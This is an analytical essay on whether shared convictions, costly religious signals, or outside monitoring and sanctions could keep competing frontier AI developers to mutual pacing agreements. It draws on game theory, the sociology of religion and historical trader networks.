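# Can shared belief systems sustain restraint among competing AI developers?

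## Why AI developers find it hard to trust each other's promises to slow down

Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In the United States they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. Many of their leaders and employees think the technology is dangerous. AI now does part of the research that produces the next generation of AI, and they fear that models will become more capable faster than anyone learns to understand or control them. A slower pace would lower that risk for everybody. But a company that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage, and it could not be sure that its rivals had slowed down too.

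In other fields, people usually handle problems of this kind through a regulator or legally enforceable contracts. Neither yet makes it safe for AI developers to rely on a rival's promise to slow down. This has led to interest in shared religious, ideological or professional convictions that would make rivals keep their promises even when doing so hurts them.

### What slowing down would mean

Restraint here means giving up a competitive gain, such as faster development, to lower a shared risk. In 2026 the industry calls this "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explains that companies would continue training but take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,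 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability, which is closer to the definition a regulator would need.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an example company that slows down by cutting research into more capable models from 64% of its computing power to 19%. The share spent on serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and safety research rises from 4% to 11%. The company would keep earning money from its existing models but would give up its place in the next round. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI improves AI at a runaway pace, by a year. They think a year is probably too little in itself and would use it to set up something more durable.

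A developer has good reason to slow down only if its rivals do too. Anthropic has written that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts the company's argument that pausing alone would only change who was in front, and that a slowdown which let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Leo Gao of OpenAI made the same point in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In September 2026, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but even then their proposals depended on joint action. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan,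 2026) observed that any of them could in theory have slowed down at any time, but that competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump stood in the way.

Each company therefore has to worry about free riders, who benefit from others' cooperation without contributing. Here, a free rider would be a developer that enjoys the safety its rivals' caution provides and uses the time to overtake them. The careful company lacks a credible commitment from its rivals, meaning a promise that it has good reason to expect them to keep even when breaking it would benefit them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind her. She would gladly let them pass if she could be sure that none of them would take the space. The same difficulty arises when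 countries agree to share medical supplies and then come under pressure to keep them during a pandemic.

One way to make a promise credible is to give up the means of breaking it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* uses the standard example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car shows the other that swerving is no longer possible. AI developers have no equally easy way to commit to slowing down, because a developer that slows down still has its chips and staff and can quickly speed up again.

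### Why contracts and regulation fall short

A contract helps only if someone can tell when a party has broken it, and research effort is hard to observe from outside. Two companies may release models at the same intervals while one puts three times as much computing power into its next model. Larsen and Dean would start with regular disclosures of how each company uses its computing power, checked by an independent auditor. Amodei would start with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access inside an AI company, and calls them the key to verifying any pacing commitment. However, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on the race between states, draws on research into why arms control is rare to explain that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but revealing much more threatens the security of the side being monitored. A company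 with valuable training methods has a similar worry about losing its commercial advantage.

Even if developers could see all of each other's work, they would still have to write down what they had promised, and "safe enough" is hard to put into a contract. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It also conceded that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release. In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* put the difficulty in its headline question, "How Smart Is Too Smart?" If the terms are vague, each company is left to judge its own compliance. A precise limit, such as a cap on computing power, is easier to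 check, but a company that learned to get more out of each chip could respect the cap and still pull ahead.

Competition law is another obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, and the classic example is an agreement to restrict output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead analyses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement, but that also leaves rivals without a promise they can rely on.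 A formal agreement carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a common auditor fall somewhere between. The features that would make a pause hold, namely commitment, notification, verification and penalties, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

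Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated the legality of an agreed slowdown as debatable. But a company's general counsel may advise against signing even without expecting to lose in court, because antitrust plaintiffs can win three times their losses. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies' public endorsement of pacing was an illegal agreement, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

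Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption. The Trump administration answered that they wanted protection from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. This suspicion seems reasonable, because leading companies could profit from a slowdown that preserved their lead, and a cartel would give much the same reasons for one as a group of worried scientists would.

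A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal order to stop is not conspiring with anyone. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed such legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. By early December, the federal government instead had an accord that company heads had signed at the White House in September. The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*; webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it "morally binding". Six companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to adopt minimum internal standards for safety controls a month later. These pledges are also voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI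 labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Even a strict American statute would apply only within the United States. No law binds developers in every country, and Amodei's own plan calls for coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible".

### The race as a game

A simple game shows how strong a conviction would have to be to sustain restraint. Two developers each choose whether to pace or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for a developer, counting both profit and danger. They are invented, and the argument depends on their order and rough spacing. The first number in each cell is for the developer, and the second is for its rival.

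| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to race or slow down. If its rival slows down, a developer gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for the rival, so both race and get 1 when they could each have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to slow down doesn't change the payoffs, so a developer that has promised still does better by racing.

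An internal cost is the loss that a person or group feels on breaking a norm it believes in, even if nobody finds out. If developers believe it is wrong to exploit a rival who is holding back, racing against a pacing rival carries an internal cost, *k*, which lowers the payoff from 5 to 5 − *k*. Pacing against a pacing rival still brings 3, so mutual pacing is stable once *k* is at least 2, because neither side gains by switching to racing.

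Mutual racing has remained stable as well. Against a rival who races, the norm has nothing to forbid, and racing still beats pacing by 1 to 0. The game now has two resting points, and which of them the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let *q* be the chance, in a developer's own estimate, that its rival will pace. Pacing is then worth 3*q* on average. Racing is worth (5 − *k*)*q* + (1 − *q*). Pacing is at least as good when

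*q* ≥ 1/(*k* − 1).

With *k* = 2, the developer paces only if it is certain of its rival. The minimum *q* drops to 1/2 with *k* = 3 and 1/3 with *k* = 4, and it keeps falling as conviction grows but never reaches zero.

So two sincere developers can still race each other. Suppose both have *k* = 3, but each sees only a 40% chance that the other shares the conviction, and expects a rival without it to race. Then *q* can be no higher than 0.4, which is below the threshold of 1/2, so both race and neither learns that it misjudged the other. Developers therefore need to know about each other's conviction, as well as hold it strongly. This is presumably why John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the employees' statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A rival learns more from a costly signal, an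 act that would not benefit someone who lacked the commitment, than from a statement. The problem gets worse with more rivals. If a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of pacing, the chance that all four pace is about 41%. Where a single racer is enough to spoil the arrangement, that is again too low for a developer with *k* = 3.

Developers could escape this problem if they believed racing was wrong whatever their rivals did. With an internal penalty *k* of 2 or more, pacing would then be the better choice even against a rival certain to race. Few people in the industry profess this belief. Anthropic's offer to slow down is conditional, and Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could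 change the payoffs that much when a state believes its survival is at stake.

They also dispute the starting point, arguing that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning and races only because it expects the other to. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone and 1 each for mutual racing. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will, even if its leaders would feel no guilt about racing. This result depends on their premise that racing brings a grave risk of war, of losing control of the AI or of losing democracy at home. For a company head who shares that fear, assurance that rivals will hold back matters more than conscience. One who thinks the danger is manageable and the market enormous still faces the payoffs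 in the first table. Outsiders cannot easily tell which view a company head holds.

### Three views of what belief could do

People who accept this account can disagree about where the missing trust might come from. One view is that shared belief can bind rivals, because developers with the same conviction would each suffer from cheating and know that the other would too. Another is that trust would come mainly from outside checks, since auditors and penalties can hold a company to its promise whatever it believes. A third is that shared belief makes the rivalry worse, because those most convinced that AI will decide the future have the strongest reason to build it first.

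Whether a shared belief sustains restraint depends largely on who shares it. Members of a single group, such as a congregation or the staff of one company, deal with each other daily, notice lapses and can expel anyone who cheats. Rival developers are separate groups. In the game's terms, a person may have a large *k* towards fellow members and none towards outsiders, so a company's staff may all believe in safety and keep their promises to one another while still racing every competitor. Their belief may even make them race harder, since, as Felstead remarks, each developer might think itself more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going. Belief can sustain pacing between companies only if each company applies the norm to its competitors as well, and the competitors know that it does.

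## The case that shared belief can bind rivals

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that promises were worth little unless some power could force both parties to keep them. No such power yet exists over AI developers. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) shaped the modern study of bargaining, did not think one was necessary. He argued that people can bind themselves by making a promise impossible, or very damaging, to break. A driver who throws out the steering wheel does this physically, and Schelling thought that feelings could do it too. Fessler and Quintelier's *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos* quotes his list of ways to commit, which includes filing a lawsuit, taking a public position, and becoming emotionally "obsessed."

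Competitors who share a conviction can rely on each other without a court if the conviction holds them to their promises as firmly as a contract would and others can see that it is real.

### Convictions that people cannot drop at will

Robert Frank, another economist, explained how a conscience could benefit the person who has it. Suppose two people open a restaurant, and each could take money from the till without the other finding out. Someone who cared only about money would steal, so anyone who understood this would choose a partner who would feel terrible about stealing. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, modelled how such tastes could develop because they bind people to actions that will later look unattractive. Blushing when lying puts a person at a disadvantage at the time, but being known to blush helps them whenever a deal depends on trust.

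This works only if others can detect the feeling and the person cannot switch it off when it becomes inconvenient. Collins explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* that emotions are reliable evidence of someone's intentions because they are hard to fake. People would stop paying attention to emotions that anyone could fake.

Guilt plays the same part in Frank's theory as the internal cost *k* does in the race between two developers. Frank also explains why people might have a high *k* and how others could notice it. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, reject the game theory behind this account and ask how much of the account is still valid. One difficulty is that once guilt has lowered the reward for cheating, the players no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, so it is misleading to say that emotions solve one. That matters little to AI developers, who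 only need to know whether a rival's guilt is strong and visible. A bigger obstacle for them is that companies don't show involuntary signs of guilt, such as blushing. Chief executives might, but their rivals see them mostly through prepared statements, and a successor may not feel the same way.

Conviction can also fade. Fessler and Quintelier distinguish subjective commitment, in which a person values a course of action for itself and would suffer only inwardly from abandoning it, from objective commitment, in which abandoning it brings external penalties. They compare an imaginary suicide bomber driven by outrage, who may falter at the last moment, with one who has recorded a video announcing his plan and knows that backing out would make outcasts of him and his family. They conclude that objective commitments send more reliable signals, but they also describe how people maintain subjective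 commitments, for example by displaying religious symbols at home. Religions do something similar on a larger scale, with rituals that other people can watch.

### How a costly ritual separates believers from fakers

The anthropologist William Irons argued that religion helps people cooperate because its rituals are hard-to-fake signs of commitment. People have always gained from hunting together, sharing food and defending one another, but a free rider will promise to help as readily as anyone else. A willingness to fast, go through a painful initiation or spend hours in prayer is better evidence of commitment than a promise. Nesse's *Evolution and the Capacity for Commitment* (2001) includes work by Irons, Schelling and Frank.

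But demanding requirements alone do not keep fakers out. When Irons lived among the Yomut Turkmen of northern Iran, it seemed obvious to him that if he stayed for good, the best way to win acceptance would be to convert to Islam and practise it conspicuously. He could have done that without believing. Sosis (2003), in *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?*, raises the same puzzle about the Hutterites, a Christian sect whose members live in farming colonies, worship daily and give up radios, jewellery and dancing. They have had extraordinarily large families, which is how evolutionary biologists measure success. If the benefits of membership outweigh the burdens, we would expect outsiders to fake belief to join.

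Sosis's answer is that the same ritual does not feel equally costly to everyone. A ritual sorts believers from fakers when

cost to a believer < benefit of being trusted < cost to a faker.

The benefit is what someone gains by belonging to the group of believers over what they could get elsewhere. Suppose the benefit is 10, and the burden of the ritual is 6 for a believer and 14 for a faker. A believer who performs it gains 4 overall, while a faker would lose 4. Only believers perform it, so anyone watching can safely trust those who do. With the benefit still at 10, this breaks down if the burden falls below 10 for a faker or rises above 10 for a believer.

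| Cost to a believer | Cost to a faker | Who performs the ritual | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Everyone | Nothing |
| 6 | 14 | Believers only | Who believes |
| 14 | 14 | Nobody | Nothing |

The ritual in the bottom row has the highest cost for a believer, but it is useless. A ritual's usefulness depends on the gap between the two costs and on where the benefit falls relative to them. *Modelling Religious Signalling* (Brusse, 2019) criticises social scientists for using the term "costly signalling" in confusing ways, and shows that it covers several different models. In some, signals are honest because faking them costs too much, while in others faking is physically impossible, as when the pitch of an animal's call depends on its body size.

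If the benefit of membership rises from 10 to 16, a faker who gives up 14 now comes out 2 ahead. Sosis expects groups in this position to raise their demands until faking is no longer worthwhile. Groups that offer more therefore have to demand more sacrifice, because free riders have more to gain by joining.

### Why belief lowers the felt cost

Sosis uses a series of graphs to explain why the burdens differ. One plots what members gain against what they invest in the group. Believers gain more than sceptics for the same investment, because their doctrine requires them to help each other and they can devote less to watching for cheats and punishing them. That makes their group worth joining but also easy to exploit.

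Another graph plots ritual intensity, such as time spent praying, on the horizontal axis. Two lines show the burden of ritual, which rises slowly for believers and steeply for sceptics. The group sets a minimum intensity for membership. If it sets the minimum well, the burden at that point is below the benefit for believers but above it for sceptics.

Believers and sceptics who fast for a day go without the same food, but the lines have different slopes because the two groups disagree about what they are giving up. A sceptic thinks of everything else she could be doing, and each extra hour is harder than the last. A believer who expects eternal damnation for breaking the fast has no attractive alternative to give up, because she thinks eating would be worse for her than continuing to fast.

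Sosis thinks much of this belief comes from the rituals themselves. Psychologists have found that people partly infer their attitudes from their own actions, and feel uncomfortable when their actions and beliefs conflict. Someone who keeps performing a public ritual without believing in it is therefore under pressure to start believing or to stop. Recruits to the Unification Church, for example, sang in groups, played sports and handed out flowers for months before anyone introduced them to its teachings. The effect is strongest on people whose views are vague or already close to the group's. Mormon missionaries, for instance, have done best where Christianity was already widespread.

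Private rituals are harder to explain, because nobody else can see whether a member skips them. Sosis points out that only believers bear their cost. In the example, a believer's cost of 6 might consist of 4 for public rituals and 2 for private ones, while a faker bears only the cost of 14 for the public rituals. On these numbers, private prayer only makes membership less attractive to the sincere. It helps the group only if it strengthens belief and so makes the public rituals feel less burdensome, which is the other reason Sosis gives. Praying alone could strengthen belief because people who do it cannot tell themselves that they were pressured into it.

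Some people still fake belief successfully. Sosis mentions the Marranos, who adopted the majority religion under coercion but kept their own beliefs. A signal can survive as long as it is honest on average, and a congregation of several hundred can tolerate a few nonbelievers. In a race between four or five companies, however, one faker may be enough to end the restraint.

### How strict churches compete with the outside world

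The economist Laurence Iannaccone reached similar conclusions from a different direction in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) and *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994). He asked why churches that ask a great deal of their members often do better than churches that ask for little. His explanation begins with the fact that members provide one another with much of what a church offers. A service is more rewarding when the others sing and care about being there, and a member in trouble depends on the others for help. People who turn up occasionally and contribute little make the church worse for everyone.

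A church can raise its members' average commitment by demanding something that puts off the half-hearted, such as unusual clothes, a strict diet or a ban on alcohol. People who value the church only slightly then leave. Charging the half-hearted more would be harder, because the church cannot easily measure enthusiasm.

The demands also change how the remaining members spend their time. Suppose an hour at church is worth 4 to a lukewarm member and an hour with friends outside is worth 5, so she goes out with her friends. If the church makes her dress in a way that embarrasses her among outsiders, the hour outside may be worth only 3, and she goes to church instead, where the other members benefit from her company. The church has made the alternative less attractive without making her more devout. Sosis and Alcorta, in *Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred* (2003), likewise note that taboos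 and visible marks of religion often stop members from making social and economic gains with outsiders. However, a church that demands too much will drive away committed people as well.

Sosis goes further, arguing that losing existing members is a greater threat to strict groups than insincere people joining. By his account, burdensome demands work partly by keeping members in the group. Members who have started to doubt find the routine increasingly hard to bear, so those who stay are mostly sincere. But some may also stay because they have nowhere else to go. Hutterites lose only about 2% of their members, and their formal English schooling ends at eighth grade, which leaves them underqualified for most jobs outside the colony. By contrast, one estimate is that up to 90% of new recruits to cults, who have known another life, leave within the first several years.

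Unlike Hutterites, AI researchers who get tired of working at a cautious company can take highly valued skills to a less cautious one. To use Iannaccone's mechanism, developers would have to make racing less rewarding for their own staff, perhaps by agreeing not to hire anyone who had worked on a project that broke the shared norm. That agreement between competitors would bring back the antitrust problem.

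### Sacrifices that persuade onlookers

Irons and Sosis treat a sacrifice as evidence of whether the person making it can be trusted. Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture evolves, thinks it also influences what other people believe. *The Evolution of Costly Displays, Cooperation and Religion* (2009) starts from the risk that people who learn from others may be misled by someone who professes a belief they do not hold because they would benefit if others held it. Learners can protect themselves by paying more attention to people whose actions would be against their interests if they did not believe what they said. Someone who calls a mushroom safe and then eats it is more convincing than someone who only recommends it. Henrich calls such actions credibility-enhancing displays and counts animal sacrifice, ritual mutilation and martyrdom among them.

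Martyrdom shows how his explanation differs from signalling theory. A martyr does not live to enjoy the group's trust, so the death is hard to explain as a way to earn that trust. But it can still persuade a crowd that the martyr's beliefs are worth dying for.

In Henrich's model, a population can stabilize with everyone holding a belief that calls for sacrifices and making them, or with nobody doing either. Which outcome prevails depends on how many people start out making sacrifices. The first can become the only stable outcome if believers value the practice more than what they give up for it, for example because they expect a reward in the afterlife.

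This is a way for shared belief to start among rivals who do not yet have it. Under signalling theory, a company that gives something up can only reveal a conviction it already holds. If Henrich is right, the sacrifice might also persuade researchers at other companies, or students choosing where to work, that the danger is real. The same reasoning can work against restraint, because a company head who warns that AI could be catastrophic and then builds it as fast as possible gives onlookers a reason to discount the warning.

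Henrich's theory also leaves open how far the resulting goodwill extends. Atran and Henrich (2010) argue that costly rituals deepen people's commitment to their religious community, and that competition between societies has linked religion to both cooperation within the group and hostility towards other groups.

### Gods who watch, and values that are not for sale

Watching people and punishing cheaters takes time and makes enemies, so each member of a group would rather leave it to the others. If everyone believes in a god who sees and punishes all cheating, that belief discourages cheating without any member having to do this work.

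Belief in a God who sees everything can greatly reduce the penalty needed to deter racing. In the race game, a developer whose rival paces gains 2 by racing. If an auditor catches one cheat in ten, the penalty must exceed 20 to deter that developer. If the developer believes that God sees every cheat, it is enough that the developer fears a penalty slightly above 2.

The closest case in this literature to trust between businesses comes from the anthropologist Jean Ensminger's work on the spread of Islam in Africa. As Sosis and Alcorta recount, she argued that conversion made trade agreements partly self-enforcing, because sincere Muslims had reasons besides money to keep their word, even when they could have got away with cheating. Muslim traders could give each other more credit and spend less on protecting themselves. Daily prayer, fasting in Ramadan, abstaining from alcohol and the pilgrimage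 to Mecca made it hard to pose as one of them. These traders ran separate businesses and had competing interests in every deal, but under their faith they were all members of one community.

Comparisons between societies are harder to interpret. One study that Sosis and Alcorta review found that societies with severe water shortages are more likely to believe in a supreme god who cares about human morality, which would make sense if the belief helps people share scarce resources. But another found the belief to be more common in unequal societies, and the anthropologist Lee Cronk argued that elites use religion to keep control. Moral language can benefit speakers at their listeners' expense, and competitors may suspect a leading AI company of using it this way when it urges them to show restraint.

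Fear of an AI catastrophe resembles fear of divine punishment, except that a catastrophe would harm careful and careless developers alike, rather than only those who cheat. A developer that expects its rivals to race anyway therefore has much less reason to hold back. The fear would deter it mainly to the extent that its own racing made the catastrophe more likely.

A conviction can also rule out some actions, whatever the reward. A sacred value is one that its holder will not trade for money or other ordinary benefits. Most parents would not sell a child, and a higher offer would only offend them. Sosis and Alcorta, following the sociologist Émile Durkheim, describe sacred things as charged with an emotion that shields them from ordinary reasoning. For someone who holds restraint sacred, no prize would be large enough to exceed the internal cost *k*. That would be useful in AI development,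 where the reward for breaking a promise could grow with every new model.

Regarding safety as sacred could also get in the way of an agreement. To set a pace, developers would have to negotiate amounts, such as how much computing power to spend on research into more capable models. Someone who holds safety sacred may refuse to bargain over percentages, or see a rival's proposal for a slightly higher limit as bad faith.

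### What the theory would require of AI companies

All of this work concerns religious communities and people who share a faith, so applying it to AI companies is an inference from the general theory. The inference has some support, because Sosis thinks that army boot camp and American student fraternity initiations may also work as costly signals, and neither depends on belief in a god.

A company cannot feel guilt or hunger, so the signal would have to come from the people who will decide whether to keep the promise once breaking it becomes tempting. A founder who controls the votes could signal personal conviction, but a chief executive whom the board can replace speaks for the company only while in the job. Employees could also send the signal if the company could not race without them and they were prepared to leave.

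The audience would be the decision-makers at rival companies, who would have to count as members of the same moral community. A sacrifice that proves loyalty to one's own company gives competitors no evidence of how that company will treat them. Other audiences may also reward a sacrifice. Suppose a faker would lose 14 in revenue by giving up a product, but its cautious image would attract customers and recruits worth 6. The net cost would be 8, which is less than the 10 that trust is worth in the earlier example, so faking would be profitable. Rivals should therefore give little weight to sacrifices that are also good advertising.

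A convincing signal would also require a greater sacrifice than in a church. Sosis assumes that believers and fakers get the same benefit from membership, but in the race game a faker gets more. Suppose that developers who do not trust each other both race, and that a convincing sacrifice persuades the rival to pace. A sincere developer's payoff then rises from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. A faker keeps racing while its rival paces, so its payoff rises from 1 to 5, a gain of 4. The sacrifice must therefore reduce a sincere developer's payoff by less than 2 and a faker's by more than 4. Giving a fixed sum to charity will not do this if both feel the loss equally. More than half of the faker's loss must come from giving up something that the sincere developer does not mind losing.

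The ability to race fits that description best. Only a developer prepared to pace whatever its rivals did would lose little by handing over the chips it would need to overtake them. A faker would lose everything it hoped to gain, and a developer whose offer to pace is conditional would lose the ability to race if a rival broke its promise.

A developer that only pretended to share the belief would look for visible sacrifices that do not slow it down. It might sign statements, fund safety research or cancel a product that was going to fail anyway, while hiding its most advanced work. It could also put up with behaving well for a while, because it may need only a short head start, whereas a religious free rider has to keep attending services for as long as she wants the benefits. If every three months of pretending loses the developer 1 unit and overtaking a trusting rival gains it 4, it comes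 out ahead as long as it can pull away within nine months.

Schelling's partial remedy for this problem is to break a large promise into a series of small ones, so that neither side ever has much to gain from a single betrayal. Developers could slow down by a few percentage points at a time and wait for their rivals to match each step. They would need less conviction at the start, but they would still need a way to see whether their rivals had done so.

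## The case that outside checks, not beliefs, do the work

A sceptic could explain the trust among Ensminger's Muslim traders without appealing to their belief in God. Traders who pray together also know each other's families, hear the same gossip and borrow from the same people. If one of them cheats, the others soon hear of it and he loses his credit and his customers, so even a trader with no faith would have reason to keep his word.

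On this view, monitoring, reputation and what people would lose by leaving produce the restraint that people credit to shared belief. If so, AI developers would need to know who is inspecting their rivals and what a rival would lose if caught cheating, and would have less need to judge each other's convictions.

### Merchants who policed one another

The economic historian Avner Greif made the best-known argument of this kind about the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo. A merchant in Egypt who shipped goods to Sicily needed an agent there to sell them, and the agent could understate the sale price and keep the difference.

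Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) and *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) that the traders prevented this by acting together. They hired one another as agents, and if an agent cheated one of them, none of the others would hire him until he made amends. News of cheating travelled in the letters they wrote anyway about prices and ships. A merchant could also compare his agent's report with what other traders in the same port had written. Around 1055, by Greif's account, word reached Old Cairo that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation.

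Collective punishment lowered the wage a merchant had to pay to keep an agent honest. Suppose an agent can steal 10 and his work is worth 2 a year to him. If only his victim dismisses him and he finds another employer within a year, he loses 2 and comes out 8 ahead. If nobody in the network hires him for ten years, he loses 20. Greif also explained why self-interest was enough to keep merchants in a boycott on behalf of someone they hardly knew. An agent whom nobody else will employ has little future income to protect, so a merchant who hired him would have to pay him more to keep him honest.

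The traders' religion does not explain whom they trusted. According to Greif, they did not employ Jewish merchants from Italy as agents, even where they expected such business to be very profitable. The Italians shared their faith but did not belong to the network of families, originally from the Baghdad region and later settled in North Africa, through which the news travelled. Faith did help to mark the boundary of that network.

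Lisa Bernstein found similar arrangements among New York's diamond dealers, many of them Orthodox Jews, in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). Dealers passed each other valuable stones on credit and sealed sales with a handshake and a Yiddish phrase meaning "luck and blessing." Members of the Diamond Dealers Club had to take disputes to its own arbitrators rather than to court. If a dealer didn't pay an award, the club posted this in its trading hall and told diamond exchanges in other countries, so he could not simply move to Antwerp and start again. Bernstein thought that as people from other backgrounds joined the trade, formal ways of spreading such information could replace some of the gossip of a close community.

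Religion could still make exclusion more painful, whatever a person felt about stealing. In *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* (2006), Barak Richman pointed out that many diamond dealers hoped to leave the business to their children, so even those close to retirement had a reputation to protect. Ultra-Orthodox brokers and cutters often had no such business to pass on, but one who cheated could lose his standing in the community around which he had built his life.

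AI developers could copy the merchants' way of sharing news more easily than their penalty. A diamond dealer makes a living by trading with other members of the club, but OpenAI does not depend on Anthropic for its sales. If rivals refused to deal with a cheating developer, it would lose little business. Customers, chip suppliers, investors or a government would have to impose most of the loss. Competitors who organised such a boycott could also face an antitrust claim.

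### Whether the traders also needed courts

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed Greif's account. They reread the evidence and argued that the Maghribi traders used courts to enforce their agreements and did business with people outside the supposed coalition. They found little sign that the whole group punished cheats. A trader's reputation mattered, but mainly to those who had dealt with him, as it does in most commerce.

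Greif replied the same year in *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?* that many of their examples were court cases unrelated to overseas agents, and that counting them made the law look more important to long-distance trade than it was. He concluded from his own count across hundreds of documents that courts played a marginal part in controlling agents.

If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, even the most famous example of trade without legal enforcement relied on the law, which would be discouraging for AI developers who hope to manage without a statute. Neither side of the debate treats conscience as the main reason agents stayed honest. But the letters are poor evidence about conscience, because people write about boycotts and lawsuits, while an agent who never considered stealing leaves no record of why.

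### Why believers still paid for guards

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied a problem closer to the AI race in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Villagers who share a pasture, a forest or an irrigation canal each gain by taking a little more, and together they can ruin it. Some communities had avoided this for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared alpine meadow than he could feed through the winter. The official who enforced the rule kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for offenders. On the irrigation canals around Valencia, the farmer waiting for water had good reason to watch the one whose turn it was.

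Penalties usually started small and grew for repeat offenders, a pattern Ostrom called graduated sanctions. In some Japanese villages, guards patrolled the common land and took cash and sake from villagers who broke the rules. A small penalty allowed for mistakes and hard years. It also reassured everyone else, since most people were willing to follow the rules only while they believed others were following them.

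Ostrom noticed that these communities kept paying for guards even though they had shared norms and members who cared about their reputations. She reasoned that the villagers would have saved the money if norms and reputation had been enough. This is probably the best evidence for the sceptical view, because it comes from places where shared beliefs were especially likely to sustain restraint. However, her cases do not show that checks could have worked without norms. Villagers had usually helped to write the rules, and guards would have had far more to do if most people had thought the rules unfair.

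Developers could adopt graduated sanctions. A company that slightly exceeded a cap on computing power might at first have to disclose the breach, then accept closer inspection, and lose access to new chips only if it exceeded the cap again. But unlike a farmer who grazes an extra cow on a shared meadow, a developer that cheats might gain a lead that nobody can reverse, in which case a mild first penalty would come too late.

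### How much checking weak belief needs

The race game needs only one more line to include outside checks. As before, a developer gains 2 by betraying a rival that paces, and *k* is its internal cost of doing so. Let *d* be the chance that someone detects the betrayal, and *L* what the developer loses once caught. Betrayal no longer pays when

*k* + *d* × *L* ≥ the gain from betrayal.

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and *L* is 5. Conviction alone contributes 0.5, well short of 2. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is also too low on its own. Weak belief and modest checking together reach 2.

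| Internal cost *k* | Lowest *d* if *L* = 5 | Lowest *d* if *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 15% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 5% |

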